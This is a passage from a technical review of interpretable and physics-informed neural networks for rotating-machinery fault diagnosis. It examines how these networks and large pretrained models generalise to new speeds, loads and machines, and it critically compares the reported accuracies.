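A physics-informed version used the loss penalty described in the previous section and also took as input the heights of the envelope spectrum at the fault frequencies. These inputs should transfer to a new speed without retraining, but the study compares the two versions only after retraining both on labelled windows from the new condition. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

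| Setting changed | Plain, last layer retrained | Physics-informed, last layer retrained | Plain, deeper layers retrained too | Physics-informed, deeper layers retrained too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, to 900 rev/min | 81 | 88 | 92 | 91 |
| Torque, to 0.1 Nm | 92 | 96 | 96 | 97 |
| Force, to 400 N | 83 | 90 | 89 | 93 |

Physics added 4 to 7 points when only the last layer could adapt. When more of the network could adapt, its effect ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 4. Labelled data from the new speed largely made up for the missing physics, much as strong backbones did in the wavelet-kernel tests.

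Gearboxes show the same contrast between speed and load. Han, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Operating Conditions for Learning-based Multi-condition Fault Diagnosis*, trained a network on a healthy gearbox and three faults under two steady conditions. They tested it on recordings of the machine switching from one condition to the other and back, so only the transitions were new. When the load switched between 20 and 15 Nm, accuracy was 100%. When the speed switched between 2,000 and 1,500 revolutions per minute, also a 25% change, average accuracy on a broken tooth was 80%.

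Han and colleagues then kept the network's learned features and replaced its final layers with a simpler classifier, fitted to the same training data. Accuracy on the broken tooth rose to 95%. The features therefore still contained the information needed for the diagnosis, and much of the loss came from the original classifier. Han and colleagues suggest that this classifier had learned distinctions tied to the training conditions. A prototype layer sits at the same point in the network, so how it is trained could matter a great deal when conditions change.

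### Resampling by shaft angle

Instead of hoping that a network learns how frequencies move, an engineer can remove most of the movement beforehand. An accelerometer takes readings at equal intervals of time. Angle resampling converts them into readings at equal steps of shaft rotation. A sensor records the shaft angle $\theta(t)$, and a program finds the times $t_k$ at which the shaft has turned by a whole number of steps:

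$$\theta(t_k) = k\,\Delta\theta, \qquad k = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$$

The program then estimates the vibration at each $t_k$ from the readings on either side. The spectrum of the new signal is in orders, so the peak from outer-ring damage in the Paderborn bearings stays at order 3.05 at any speed. At 64,000 readings per second, successive blows are 838 readings apart at 1,500 revolutions per minute and 1,397 apart at 900. After resampling to 2,048 readings per turn, they are about 671 apart at both speeds. Resampling also works while the shaft is accelerating, when dividing the frequency axis by one average speed would leave the peaks smeared.

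Resampling by angle makes the resonances shift with speed. In the bevel gearbox example, ringing at 3,000 Hz drops from order 100 to order 75 as the speed rises. A wavelet kernel that matched the ringing before resampling would no longer match it at every speed. For bearing faults, it is better to filter the signal around the resonance in hertz, take the envelope, and then resample by angle. The resonance stays at a fixed frequency during filtering, and the envelope spectrum has its peaks at fixed orders.

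Resampling depends on an accurate shaft angle. A 2% error in speed moves the outer-ring peak from order 3.05 to about 3.11, still far from the inner-ring peak at 4.95. The same error moves the meshing frequency of a 21-tooth gear by 0.42 orders, almost half the distance to the nearest side peak. Resampling also does not remove the effects of load, including stronger vibration and changes in how the bearing slips.

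Researchers have already combined these ideas with neural networks. *Multi-Condition Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems* (2024), a survey, lists a convolutional network that uses angle-resampled bearing data. *Modulated differentiable STFT and balanced spectrum metric for freight train wheelset bearing* (2024) cites a speed-normalised autoencoder and a network that combines orders with wavelets. Isolating the effect of resampling would require training the same network with and without it and testing both at a speed not used in training. The closest evidence so far comes from Decker and colleagues, whose readable rule found more faults than their convolutional network at 900 revolutions per minute but also raised more false alarms.

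### Classifying by distance to a prototype

The prototype matching network of Chen and colleagues, which also appears in Chen's thesis, has no built-in correction for speed. Its input is an ordinary spectrum of 1,024 values. An autoencoder condenses this to 64 numbers, written $z$, and learns to rebuild the spectrum from them. Each fault class has a prototype $p_k$, which is also a list of 64 numbers. At the start of training, the network converts squared distances into probabilities as follows:

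$$P(k) = \frac{\exp(-\|z-p_k\|^2)}{\sum_j \exp(-\|z-p_j\|^2)}.$$

The class with the nearest prototype gets the highest probability. The part of the autoencoder that rebuilds spectra can also turn a prototype into a spectrum, so an engineer can inspect a typical example of each fault.

Although the classification has a clear meaning, it is almost the same calculation as an ordinary last layer. Multiplying out the square gives

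$$-\|z-p_k\|^2 = 2p_k^{\top}z - \|p_k\|^2 - \|z\|^2.$$

The last term is the same for every class, so it cancels when the network compares them. This leaves a weighted sum of the 64 numbers plus a constant. Suppose there are only two numbers, with $z = (2, 1)$ and prototypes $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$. The squared distances are 2 and 5, and the weighted sums plus their constants are 3 and 0. Both calculations put the first class ahead by 3, which gives it a probability of 95%.

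The equivalence can become inexact during training because the network has another set of adjustable weights between the distances and the probabilities. If these weights give $\|z\|^2$ a larger coefficient for one class than for another, it no longer cancels. But the distance rule itself barely restricts the classifier, because with four classes and 64 numbers, some choice of prototypes can reproduce nearly any linear classifier.

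Training differs more. Besides classification and reconstruction errors, Chen and colleagues penalise signals that are far from every prototype, prototypes that are far from every signal, and prototypes that are close to one another. These penalties pull each class into a tight cluster.

Chen and colleagues tested the penalties separately on the bevel gearbox, with reconstruction switched off. Without penalties, the prototype layer with squared distances did about as well as a plain linear layer. Accuracy rose as they strengthened the penalties, so the benefit came almost entirely from training with penalties rather than from classifying by distance.

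### A reversal without an unseen speed

The earlier experiment with noisy, partly blanked spectra tested the networks under familiar conditions. The spectra came from a planetary gearbox at a single speed, and Chen and colleagues split the windows at random. Averaged over the four levels of disturbance, the convolutional network scored 92.8% without prototypes and 96.6% with them, while the autoencoder scored 97.3% without them and 97.4% with them.

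The test on new conditions used the bevel gearbox with healthy, worn, pitted and cracked gears. The gearbox ran at two speeds, each with and without load. The table gives accuracy in per cent; guessing among the four gear states would score 25%.

| Left out of training | Convolutional | Convolutional with prototypes | Autoencoder | Autoencoder with prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 rev/min, loaded | 37.7 | 48.9 | 80.9 | 75.4 |
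| 1,800 rev/min, unloaded | 94.9 | 52.8 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| 2,400 rev/min, loaded | 92.7 | 78.8 | 75.1 | 75.0 |
| 2,400 rev/min, unloaded | 86.3 | 65.2 | 76.7 | 99.5 |
| Both speeds, unloaded | 56.3 | 50.1 | 96.0 | 95.5 |
| Both speeds, loaded | 51.9 | 59.8 | 61.5 | 67.2 |
| Average | 70.0 | 59.3 | 81.7 | 85.4 |

Every task includes both speeds in training, so the experiment can't show how prototypes handle a new speed. The first four tasks each leave out one combination of speed and load, and the last two leave out a load altogether. On the two tasks with a new load, the plain convolutional network averaged 54.1% and the one with prototypes 55.0%, so the average loss of 10.7 points came entirely from the new combinations. One task, 1,800 revolutions per minute without load, accounts for 7 of those points.

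The two convolutional networks may have different feature extractors. Chen and colleagues took the plain network from the benchmark of Zhao and colleagues, and the prototype network from a separate 2024 paper on faults absent from training. They describe the prototype network as a convolutional feature extractor followed by a prototype layer, but do not say whether its other layers match those of the plain network. Part of its gain under familiar conditions and part of its loss under new ones could therefore come from the feature extractor rather than the prototype layer.

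The autoencoders are a better match, because Chen and colleagues state that they replaced only the final classifier. Even so, the ordinary classifier has several layers, and only the prototype version has the clustering penalties. The 3.7-point gain also comes almost entirely from one task, where accuracy rose from 76.7% to 99.5%. On the other five, the autoencoder averaged 82.65% without prototypes and 82.58% with them. The paper does not report how much these scores varied across training runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the large gain would recur.

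The reversal shows that a gain under familiar conditions is a poor reason to expect one elsewhere. Of the eight networks in the study, the convolutional one with prototypes ranked third on the planetary gearbox and last on the bevel gearbox. Another distance-based network, which uses the average of each class's training examples as its prototype, fell from fourth to seventh. But the gearboxes and faults changed along with the conditions, and Chen and colleagues do not report how the plain and prototype versions compare under familiar conditions on the bevel gearbox. Nor does the reversal show that reasoning by prototypes is incompatible with generalisation, since a prototype layer can represent nearly the same classifiers as a linear layer, and the autoencoder did no worse with one on average.

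The rebuilt prototypes show a problem with averaging over speeds. When training included both speeds, the typical spectrum for a fault had peaks at both 630 and 840 Hz and at their multiples, which the gearbox can't produce while running at one steady speed. Chen and colleagues also tried two, three and four prototypes per fault in tests that mixed up to four operating conditions, but one per fault did better overall. If the frequency axis were in orders, the meshing peaks from both speeds would coincide, and a single prototype could represent both without two sets of peaks.

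### Wavelets and frequency guidance

Zhu, Long and Yuan (2026) replaced physical kernels with free ones in a test under new conditions. In *Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization*, they used 32 Morlet wavelets as the first layer of a larger system that must diagnose known faults and reject faults absent from training. They scored it by the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, which is low if either accuracy is low. Replacing the wavelets with an ordinary convolution lowered this score. Removing the attention step that weights frequency bands lowered it more, and using one rejection threshold for all classes lowered it most.

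Zhu and colleagues' kernel comparison barely tests their idea that the wavelets protect against the frequency shifts caused by speed changes. Speed fell by 2.4% and 1.1% in the two CWRU tasks, and only torque or force changed in the two Paderborn tasks. The trained wavelets also have fixed centre frequencies in hertz, so they can't follow a meshing or fault frequency as speed changes.

Two other Paderborn tasks raised the speed from 900 to 1,500 revolutions per minute. The full system scored 87.4% and 98.8% on these, only 1.6 and 0.5 points above the best competing method. Its largest lead, almost 15 points, came on a task that changed only the radial force. Each window held only 1,024 readings, too few to measure the rate of the blows, so high scores across speeds probably depend on the ringing or on features of familiar bearings.

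Researchers can also build frequency knowledge into the training data. Tu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Frequency Guidance into Multi-source Domain Generalization for Bearing Fault Diagnosis*, split each signal into the strengths of its frequencies and their phases (how the waves line up in time). Their system learned to alter both parts so that a signal from one training speed resembled a signal from another. They then trained an ordinary ResNet18 on the original and altered signals.

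The test used a rotor with seven crack depths, with training at two of three speeds (1,000, 1,200 and 1,400 revolutions per minute) and testing on the third. The plain ResNet18 averaged 55.3% accuracy. Training on the altered signals raised this to 80.3%, and adding a loss that separates the classes raised it to 82.2%. The gain is far larger than the spread between runs, and it occurred at all three test speeds. However, the network that makes the diagnosis has no interpretable structure, so the result is evidence for varied training signals rather than built-in interpretability.

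The same study also reports a gain from 57.9% to 84.0% on CWRU. The domains in that test are damage sizes at a single load, so it tests generalisation across different damaged bearings rather than across operating conditions.

In Tu and colleagues' tests, the plain ResNet18's scores had a standard deviation of 2 to 7 points over five training runs, depending on the test speed. Several of the differences between the prototype networks on single tasks are no larger than that, so they may be due to chance.

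Other recent designs also keep domain knowledge outside the network's interpretable structure. The review *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026) describes a method that combines a model of bearing motion with a training loss that links features of the same fault across machines and operating conditions. The method outperformed common domain-generalisation methods. In *A prompt-guided domain generalization network with post-hoc interpretability for mechanical fault diagnosis*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2026) used prompts containing technical knowledge to help separate fault features from other influences. They report strong generalisation on three datasets, but explain the diagnoses post hoc, by disturbing physical features and measuring the effect.

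### Giving the network the speed and load

Another approach is to provide the operating condition as an input. This constrains the network less than resampling does, because the network has to learn from examples at several speeds to divide a peak's frequency by the shaft speed.

Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, trained such a system on ten public bearing datasets. Its inputs include vibration, spectra, shaft speed, load, bearing dimensions and the calculated fault frequencies. A language model with about three billion parameters combines them. Training is also designed to keep information about speed and load out of the final features, so that the diagnosis does not depend directly on either.

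For each test, Zou and colleagues trained on every operating condition in a dataset except the one being tested, so the network had already seen the Paderborn bearings in training. They took the competing methods' scores from an earlier benchmark. The table compares their accuracy on Paderborn, in per cent, with that of ordinary training and of the competing method with the best average.

| Condition left out | Ordinary training | Best rival on average | With condition inputs |
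|---|---|---|---|
| 900 rev/min | 32.5 | 39.5 | 64.9 |
| 1,500 rev/min, harder loads | 76.9 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
| 1,500 rev/min, easiest load | 98.7 | 99.0 | 94.2 |

The gain is largest at the unseen speed, where knowing the speed should matter most, and the system does worse than both rivals on the easiest condition. This fits the idea that condition inputs help, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect, because Zou and colleagues report no version without the speed, load and geometry. The system also learned from nine other datasets, used a far larger network and took several additional kinds of input.

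One rival method in the benchmark adds a centre loss, which pulls the features of each class together, much as the prototype network's clustering penalties do. That method averaged 70.2%, compared with 71.2% for ordinary training. Tight clusters therefore don't reliably improve accuracy under new conditions, even though they seemed to help on the bevel gearbox.

Zou and colleagues' system could not reliably diagnose faults at a speed missing from its training data, even when it was trained on speeds either side and given the speed as an input. On a dataset with shaft speeds from 20 to 65 turns per second, accuracy was 88% when they left the lowest speed out of training, 63% when they left out the highest, and 77% and 57% for two speeds in between. These results do not consistently support their conclusion that the system works well between training conditions and deteriorates beyond them.

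## What happens when the model moves to another machine?

A network that receives no data from the new machine usually fails on it. In the broadest recent test, Zou and colleagues' system averaged about 40% accuracy on ten datasets it had not trained on, even though its inputs included the calculated fault frequencies. Some interpretable networks have scored above 95% between machines, but only with domain adaptation, which lets them train on unlabelled windows from the new machine. Removing the interpretable part from these networks sometimes lowers accuracy by a few points and sometimes drastically. Nobody appears to have compared interpretable networks with large pretrained models on the same transfer between machines.

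### What changes between two rigs

The sensor measures the blows in the bearing after the structure has reshaped them. With $s(t)$ for the series of blows, $h(t)$ for the response of the structure between bearing and sensor, and $n(t)$ for noise, the signal is

$$x(t) = (h * s)(t) + n(t).$$

A new machine has a different $h$ and $n$, and its bearing geometry and speed change the timing of $s$. The table compares how these changes affect two kinds of built-in physics. The first is a wavelet or band-pass filter with a learned frequency. The second is an envelope spectrum with its frequency axis divided by the bearing's own fault frequencies.

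| What changes | Filter with a learned frequency | Scaled envelope spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| Resonances | Fails unless the new machine also rings inside the filter's band | Peaks stay in place, but their heights change |
| Sensor position | Same problem, because the path to the sensor favours some resonances | Peaks stay in place unless the signal becomes too weak |
| Sampling rate | Shifts if the network stores the frequency as a fraction of the sampling rate | Unaffected if the rate is known and the window is long enough |
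| Bearing geometry | Mostly unaffected | Unaffected if the dimensions are known |
| Noise | Depends on whether the new noise falls inside the band | Depends on whether other parts produce impacts at a similar rate |
| How the damage arose | Blunt damage may excite less ringing | Peaks can shrink or vanish |

SincNet and TFN express filter frequencies as fractions of the sampling rate, so their filters shift if the new machine is recorded at a different rate. A filter that learned to pass 3,000 Hz from recordings with 50,000 readings per second will pass 6,000 Hz at 100,000. Resampling both machines' recordings to a common rate solves this but loses the frequencies above half the lower rate.

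Resonances are harder to correct for. Suppose that a blow makes the housing ring at a frequency $f_0$, with an amplitude that decays as $e^{-t/\tau}$. A filter that passes everything between $f_1$ and $f_2$ captures this share of the ringing's energy:

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\Big[\arctan\big(2\pi\tau(f_2-f_0)\big) - \arctan\big(2\pi\tau(f_1-f_0)\big)\Big].$$

If the first rig rings at 3,000 Hz with a decay time of one millisecond, and the network learns a filter from 2,500 to 3,500 Hz, the filter captures 80% of the ringing's energy. If the second rig rings at 4,500 Hz, the same filter captures only 2.5%. A network that recognises damage by the energy in this band could easily label a cracked bearing on the second rig healthy.

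The rate of impacts from a damaged bearing does not depend on the frequency at which the machine rings after each impact. Outer-ring damage produces a peak in the envelope spectrum at 76.4 Hz for a Paderborn bearing running at 1,500 revolutions per minute, and at about 105 Hz for the CWRU drive-end bearing at 1,750. Dividing each peak's frequency by the outer-ring fault frequency calculated for that bearing at that speed puts both peaks at 1.

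Dividing frequencies by shaft speed corrects for a change of speed but not for a change of bearing, because fault frequencies also depend on the bearing's geometry. In a bearing with 12 balls, each a fifth as wide as the circle they run on, outer-ring damage produces a peak at 4.8 times the shaft speed. In the Paderborn bearings, inner-ring damage produces a peak at nearly the same multiple, 4.95.

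The scaled spectrum has weaknesses too. An operator may not know the bearing's dimensions, and slip moves the peaks by several per cent. Analysts often filter the signal around a resonance before they compute the envelope, and keeping the old machine's filter band would bring back the original problem.

### Artificial and natural damage

The origin of the damage can affect how well a model generalises, even on the same rig. The Paderborn collection can be used to test this because it includes bearings of one type with either artificial damage or natural damage from accelerated wear. Vieira and colleagues note that models trained on the artificial damage generalise poorly to the natural damage.

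A master's thesis by Najah (2026), *Machine Learning and Deep Learning Approaches for Anomaly Detection and Fault Diagnostics*, shows how different the signals from artificial and natural damage are. Kurtosis measures how spiky a signal is. In one representative recording of each kind, it was 11.6 for artificial outer-ring damage and 11.8 for artificial inner-ring damage, but 2.6 and 2.2 for natural damage. Pure random noise has a kurtosis of 3, so the natural damage showed no sign of sharp impacts on this measure. Across all 2,559 recordings, natural damage overlapped with healthy bearings in both kurtosis and overall signal strength.

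The fault frequencies transferred better, but still not well. The outer-ring peak in the envelope spectrum was still at the frequency given by the formula, but its height was about 0.11 instead of 0.30. The peak for the natural inner-ring fault reached only about 0.065. A network that had learned its peak-height threshold from artificial damage could miss both faults.

Najah then trained four standard classifiers on features that included the heights of these peaks. The classifiers were nearly perfect when the training and test data contained the same kind of damage, artificial or natural. When they were trained on one kind and tested on the other, performance "collapses for every modality" (vibration, motor current and both together). Classifiers trained on artificial damage failed mainly on natural inner-ring damage and on bearings with damage to both rings.

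Part of this collapse was unavoidable. None of the artificially damaged bearings has damage to both rings, so no classifier could have learned that class from them. The test bearings were also absent from the training data, in addition to being naturally damaged. When Najah held out one bearing at a time, without restricting the data to one kind of damage, macro-F1 fell from as much as 0.998 to 0.57. The worst failures included three bearings with dents from debris, which the artificial set also lacks.

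A fairer test would always use test bearings unseen in training and vary only whether the training damage was artificial or natural. *A Robust Deep Learning System for Motor Bearing Fault Detection* (2023) uses two protocols close to this. One trains on artificial damage and tests on natural damage. The other trains on three naturally damaged or healthy bearings per class, tests on two more, and averages the results over ten such combinations. The paper describes the second as less challenging.

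Detecting damage seems to transfer better than identifying its type. In the experiment by Decker and colleagues from the opening section, a convolutional network trained on artificial damage missed few natural faults at the same speed, while their readable rule missed a quarter of them. Weak peaks from natural damage would explain why the rule did worse even though its physics was right.

### How adaptation works, and how it fails

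Domain adaptation can correct for some of these differences by making the labelled windows from the old machine (the source) and the unlabelled ones from the new machine (the target) look alike to the network. A common loss function is

$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda \left\| \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \phi(z_i^S) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \phi(z_j^T) \right\|^2.$$

The first term measures mistakes on the source labels. In the second, $z^S$ and $z^T$ are the network's features for source and target windows, and $\phi$ is a fixed transformation that lets the averages reflect more than the means of the features. Here $\lambda$ is the weight of the second term, not the joint error from the theory section. If $\phi$ left the features unchanged, a feature that averaged 2 on the source and 5 on the target would add 9 to the sum. Training therefore favours features that are similar on both machines.

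Matching the overall averages of source and target does not ensure that their fault classes match. The network can pair the target's inner-ring windows with the source's outer-ring windows, and vice versa, and the averages will agree just as well. With four equally common classes, this swap alone reduces accuracy to 50%. In the Ben-David bound, the swap appears as a large joint error, which the second term of the loss does not measure.

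### Wavelets and spectrograms inside an adapting network

Chao He and colleagues at Beijing Jiaotong University have built three networks that combine adaptation with signal processing. *Interpretable Physics-informed Domain Adaptation Paradigm for Cross-machine Transfer Diagnosis*, by He, Shi, Liu and Li (2024), introduces WIDAN. Its first-layer weights start as Laplace or Morlet wavelets, and the source and target have separate copies of that layer. Training can move the weights away from these wavelets, so they restrict the layer less than a constraint would. The design needs target data for the target's copy, so it can't be used for domain generalisation.

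In an example on WIDAN's code page, wavelet starting weights raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 63.79% to 77.19%. The example uses only Paderborn data, so it shows a benefit across operating conditions on one rig but doesn't test transfer to another machine.

The second network, IDSN (He, Shi and Li, 2023), uses a short-time Fourier transform as its interpretable layer. The transform slides a window along the signal and computes the spectrum of each piece, producing a spectrogram. At a sampling rate $f_s$, a window of $n$ readings can separate frequencies about $f_s/n$ apart and moments about $n/f_s$ apart, so a longer window gives finer frequency resolution but coarser time resolution.

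Engineers normally choose $n$ by hand. IDSN learns it by tying it to a continuous parameter $\theta$. For a bell-shaped window,

$$W_\theta[m] = \exp\!\left(-\frac{m^2}{2\theta^2}\right), \qquad \frac{\partial W_\theta[m]}{\partial \theta} = \frac{m^2}{\theta^3}\,W_\theta[m], \qquad n = 6\theta,$$

where $m$ counts readings from the centre. A small change in $\theta$ changes the window smoothly, so the training program can follow its effect on the loss, including the adaptation term. The layer has no other learned parameter, and an ordinary image network such as ResNet-18 interprets the spectrogram.

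He, Shi and Li tested IDSN on a test bench with bearings of the size used in high-speed train traction motors. The labelled source data came from CWRU, a collection by Jiangnan University in China, and their own laboratory rig. For each class, a task used 20 labelled source windows, 20 unlabelled target windows, and another 480 target windows for testing. On six tasks with the train bearings running at the equivalent of 165 km/h, IDSN averaged 99.95% accuracy, while nine other adaptation methods averaged between 20 and 91%.

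That comparison is weak evidence for the spectrogram layer. He, Shi and Li changed only the adaptation loss between methods, so the other methods presumably had the layer too. If they did, a readable spectrogram does not guarantee a successful transfer.

The layer also doesn't make data from the two machines look alike by itself. At the sampling rates listed in the paper, a window of 222 readings separates frequencies 225 Hz apart on the Jiangnan recordings and 450 Hz apart on the train bearings. The Jiangnan shaft turns at 600 revolutions per minute, so the Jiangnan windows cover only a fifth of a turn. That is too short to show the rate of the blows, so the network has to rely on the ringing and other features that depend on the machine.

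### Removing only the spectrogram layer

He, Shi and Li also trained eight backbones with and without the differentiable transform, an ablation that most studies of transfer lack. The source was the Jiangnan data at 600 revolutions per minute, and the target was the train bearings at the equivalent of 300 km/h. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Backbone | With the layer | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
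| MobileNetV3 | 99.23 | 97.50 | 1.73 |
| DenseNet-121 | 96.43 | 93.98 | 2.45 |
| WDCNN, image version | 99.59 | 96.63 | 2.96 |
| MIXCNN, image version | 99.11 | 93.75 | 5.36 |
| DRSN-CW, image version | 98.78 | 66.38 | 32.40 |
| GhostNet | 99.95 | 50.00 | 49.95 |
| ResNet-18 | 98.37 | 47.50 | 50.87 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 99.74 | 22.81 | 76.93 |

The paper prints a gain of 80.87 for ResNet-18, but its own accuracies differ by 50.87.

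No backbone did better without the layer, so the interpretable part did not lower accuracy on this transfer. The size of the benefit is less clear. Four networks reached at least 93% without the layer. In the other four, adaptation seems to have matched the wrong classes or never separated them, since several scores are close to 25 or 50%. Five results among the rival methods in the earlier comparison are exactly 25.00%. When a transfer either works or fails completely, a gain of 50 points may only mean that one training run failed. He, Shi and Li averaged five repetitions but used the same random seed throughout, which may have hidden how often this happens.

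The benefit probably comes from using a spectrogram, not from learning its window. He, Shi and Li tested five train speeds in a separate ablation with their laboratory rig as the source. With an ordinary adaptation loss, a fixed window averaged 99.5% and a learned one 84.2%. With recordings from the same rig at twice the sampling rate, the fixed window averaged 96.3% and the learned one 99.6%. The learned window reached 99.7 to 99.8% at both sampling rates only after they softened the source labels to make the network less confident in them.

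Another doubt concerns the learning rate for $\theta$. In one test, accuracy was 56.7% with a rate of 0.001 and 99.3% with a rate of 2.0. He, Shi and Li report that the best result comes from one of three rates between 1.0 and 2.0. Choosing among them by target accuracy would require target labels, which an adaptation task is supposed to lack.

The target data were unrealistic as well. Picking 20 windows per class requires already knowing the classes. Unlabelled data from a newly installed machine will be almost entirely healthy, so matching their averages to those of source data that are three-quarters faulty would pull healthy windows towards the faults. The paper also does not mention using different bearings for the adaptation and test windows.

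Transfers between CWRU and Jiangnan are easier to repeat because both datasets are public. On six of them, IDSN scored between 96.0 and 100%, while five rival methods scored between 25 and 89%. For outer-ring faults in these two datasets, the layer also made the machines harder to tell apart. According to the paper's distance measure, a classifier guessing which machine a signal came from was wrong about 26% of the time without the layer and 49% with it. The layer therefore reduced divergence, the part of the Ben-David bound that can be estimated from unlabelled data.

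### Freight-train bearings at varying speed

The third network, pyDSN, had the hardest target of the three. In *Interpretable Modulated Differentiable STFT and Physics-informed Balanced Spectrum Metric*, He, Shi and colleagues (2024) adapted it from laboratory rigs to the wheelset bearings of heavy freight trains under fluctuating speed. pyDSN adds a learned mask to the differentiable transform, along with a training loss that rewards good-quality spectrograms.

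pyDSN averaged 96.97%. Nine other networks with built-in signal processing, including SincNet, TFN and WIDAN, averaged between 31 and 74%. Networks without any such structure averaged between 37 and 56%. The two ranges overlap, so built-in signal processing was no guarantee of a better transfer. Some of these designs beat every unconstrained network, and at least one fell below all of them.

This is one of the few tests of SincNet and TFN across machines, and it makes their gains on familiar bearings less persuasive. But He and colleagues, who invented pyDSN, ran the rival networks themselves, and a network designed for one machine may need different settings for another. In their ablations, they removed the mask design and the physical loss but never the whole transform. pyDSN's 23-point lead over the next-best structured network therefore can't be credited to interpretability, which that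 network also has.

A method can also use physics to do part of the alignment before adaptation begins. *Physics Informed Cross Domain Fault Diagnosis for Rolling Bearings under Robustness* first converts the signals' frequencies to multiples of shaft speed, on the grounds that speed is a major source of domain shift. It then matches the remaining statistics of source and target, and trains the model on its own most credible predictions for the target. By the reasoning above, the first step should help more between machines with similar bearings than between machines whose bearing geometry differs.

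### No data from the new machine

Domain generalisation is a stricter test. It also rules out one form of leakage, because no test bearing can have appeared in training if all the training data come from other rigs. Vieira and colleagues found that only a few studies isolate whole datasets in this way.

Zou and colleagues trained their multimodal system on nine bearing datasets and tested it on a tenth without any adjustment, repeating this so that each of the ten was the test dataset once. They then fine-tuned it with five labelled windows per fault and operating condition, from at most three conditions. The table shows accuracy in per cent for seven of the ten test datasets.

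| Target | Fault type, no target data | Healthy or damaged, no target data | Fault type, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paderborn | 41.0 | 62.8 | 82.2 |
| Jiangnan | 47.9 | 66.1 | 99.5 |
| MFPT | 47.7 | 71.6 | 100.0 |
| XJTU | 20.3 | 68.0 | 95.6 |
| IMS | 43.9 | 68.6 | 75.0 |
| SQV | 63.3 | 85.8 | 98.6 |
| HUST | 28.4 | 76.5 | 57.4 |

This HUST dataset seems to be different from the Hanoi one described earlier, because its operating conditions differ only in speed. On the other three targets, accuracy without target data was between 31 and 42%, compared with 20% for guessing among the five possible answers. Zou and colleagues conclude that the system cannot yet reliably diagnose faults on a new machine without labelled examples.

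The paper gives a more optimistic assessment of the system's ability to tell healthy from damaged bearings, where accuracy was mostly between 60 and 90%. But damaged bearings outnumber healthy ones in many datasets. On the full Paderborn collection, always answering "damaged" would score about 81%, well above the system's 62.8%.

The fault frequencies did not help more partly because nothing makes the system rely on inputs that stay the same across machines. It receives the fault frequencies and an image of the envelope spectrum, which together are nearly everything needed for the scaled spectrum described above. But it also receives the raw vibration, other spectral images and some thirty statistics, and the machine-specific inputs work just as well on the training datasets. The system would also have to learn, from a limited number of bearing designs, to divide a peak's frequency by the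 calculated fault frequency.

A constraint could force the network to rely on the scaled envelope spectrum by removing every other input. This would directly test the main argument for using built-in physics across machines. The test would take little effort because the datasets are public, but no published study seems to have run it on many rigs.

General-purpose methods for domain generalisation offer little help in the meantime. In the Paderborn benchmark by Zhao, Zio and Shen, discussed in the previous section, only two of seven such methods beat ordinary training, and the better one did so by one point. Those tests changed the operating condition but not the rig, so they were easier than moving to another machine.

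### Is scale a better answer than structure?

Large pretrained models take the opposite approach, imposing little structure and relying on varied data to cover new machines. One such model, UniFault, is a transformer pretrained on about nine billion readings from ten bearing datasets. According to Zou and colleagues, it reached 77.0% on Paderborn and 82.9% on IMS after fine-tuning with 100 labelled windows. Their own system scored 82.2% with 45 windows and 75.0% with 20.

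Each model therefore leads on one dataset, with different amounts of labelled data. The comparison also favours UniFault in one respect because, according to Zou and colleagues, its pretraining already included these target datasets. Even nine billion readings may not be enough to learn any machine, since the earlier experiments on new bearings suggest that the number of different bearings and rigs matters more than the number of readings.

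In *An LLM-based Two-Stage Transformer Framework for Cross-Domain Bearing Fault Diagnosis*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a much smaller model, with 43 million parameters and the structure of the language model GPT-2. They trained it on three datasets and adapted it to a fourth. One part of the model resembles a prototype layer. It stores the average features of each fault in the training datasets and uses them to emphasise similar stretches of the new signal. With 10% of the target windows labelled, the model averaged 92.61%, which was 17.24 points more than another method based on a language model.

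Ten per cent is a lot of labelled data, between 486 and 3,372 windows depending on the dataset. On Paderborn, the hardest target, the two methods scored about the same, at 85 to 87%. There is some doubt about which recordings produced that result, because Wang and colleagues list a different bearing type and a sampling rate of 25.6 kHz, whereas the Paderborn collection uses type 6203 bearings sampled at 64 kHz.

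Large models can also use physical knowledge. In *Progressive Knowledge-Guided Large Language Model Framework for Bearing Fault Diagnosis*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) turn 81 features, some of them tied to fault frequencies, into a text description for a language model with six billion parameters. They report an average accuracy of 98.49% on four public datasets, but this alone does not show that the model transfers to an unseen machine.

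The next table sets the main transfers side by side, with accuracy in per cent.

| System | Training machines → new machine | Target data in training | Accuracy | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDSN | CWRU → Jiangnan, and the reverse | 20 unlabelled windows per class | 96–100 | 25–89, other adaptation methods |
| IDSN | Laboratory rigs → train-motor bearings | 20 unlabelled windows per class | 99.95 on average | 20–91, other adaptation methods |
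| pyDSN | Laboratory rigs → freight-train bearings | Unlabelled windows | 96.97 on average | 31–74 with signal processing, 37–56 without |
| Zou and colleagues | Nine datasets → a tenth | None | 20–63 | None |
| Zou and colleagues | Nine datasets → a tenth | Five labelled windows per fault and condition | 57–100 | UniFault, on two datasets |
| Wang, Cheng and colleagues | Three datasets → a fourth | 10% of windows, labelled | 92.61 on average | 75.37, another language-model method |

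No row directly compares a large model with a network that has physical structure. Ranking them by the accuracy column would be misleading, because the amount of target data explains much of the difference. For example, the average accuracy of Zou and colleagues' system rose from about 40% to about 80% with a few labelled windows of target data.

The results overlap most closely on the Jiangnan data. IDSN, a small network with one interpretable layer, averaged 97.1% there, using one labelled source dataset and 80 unlabelled target windows for each speed. Zou and colleagues' system, which has billions of parameters, reached 99.5%, using nine labelled source datasets and about 60 labelled target windows across three speeds. IDSN was therefore 2.4 points less accurate, but it needed no target labels for training.

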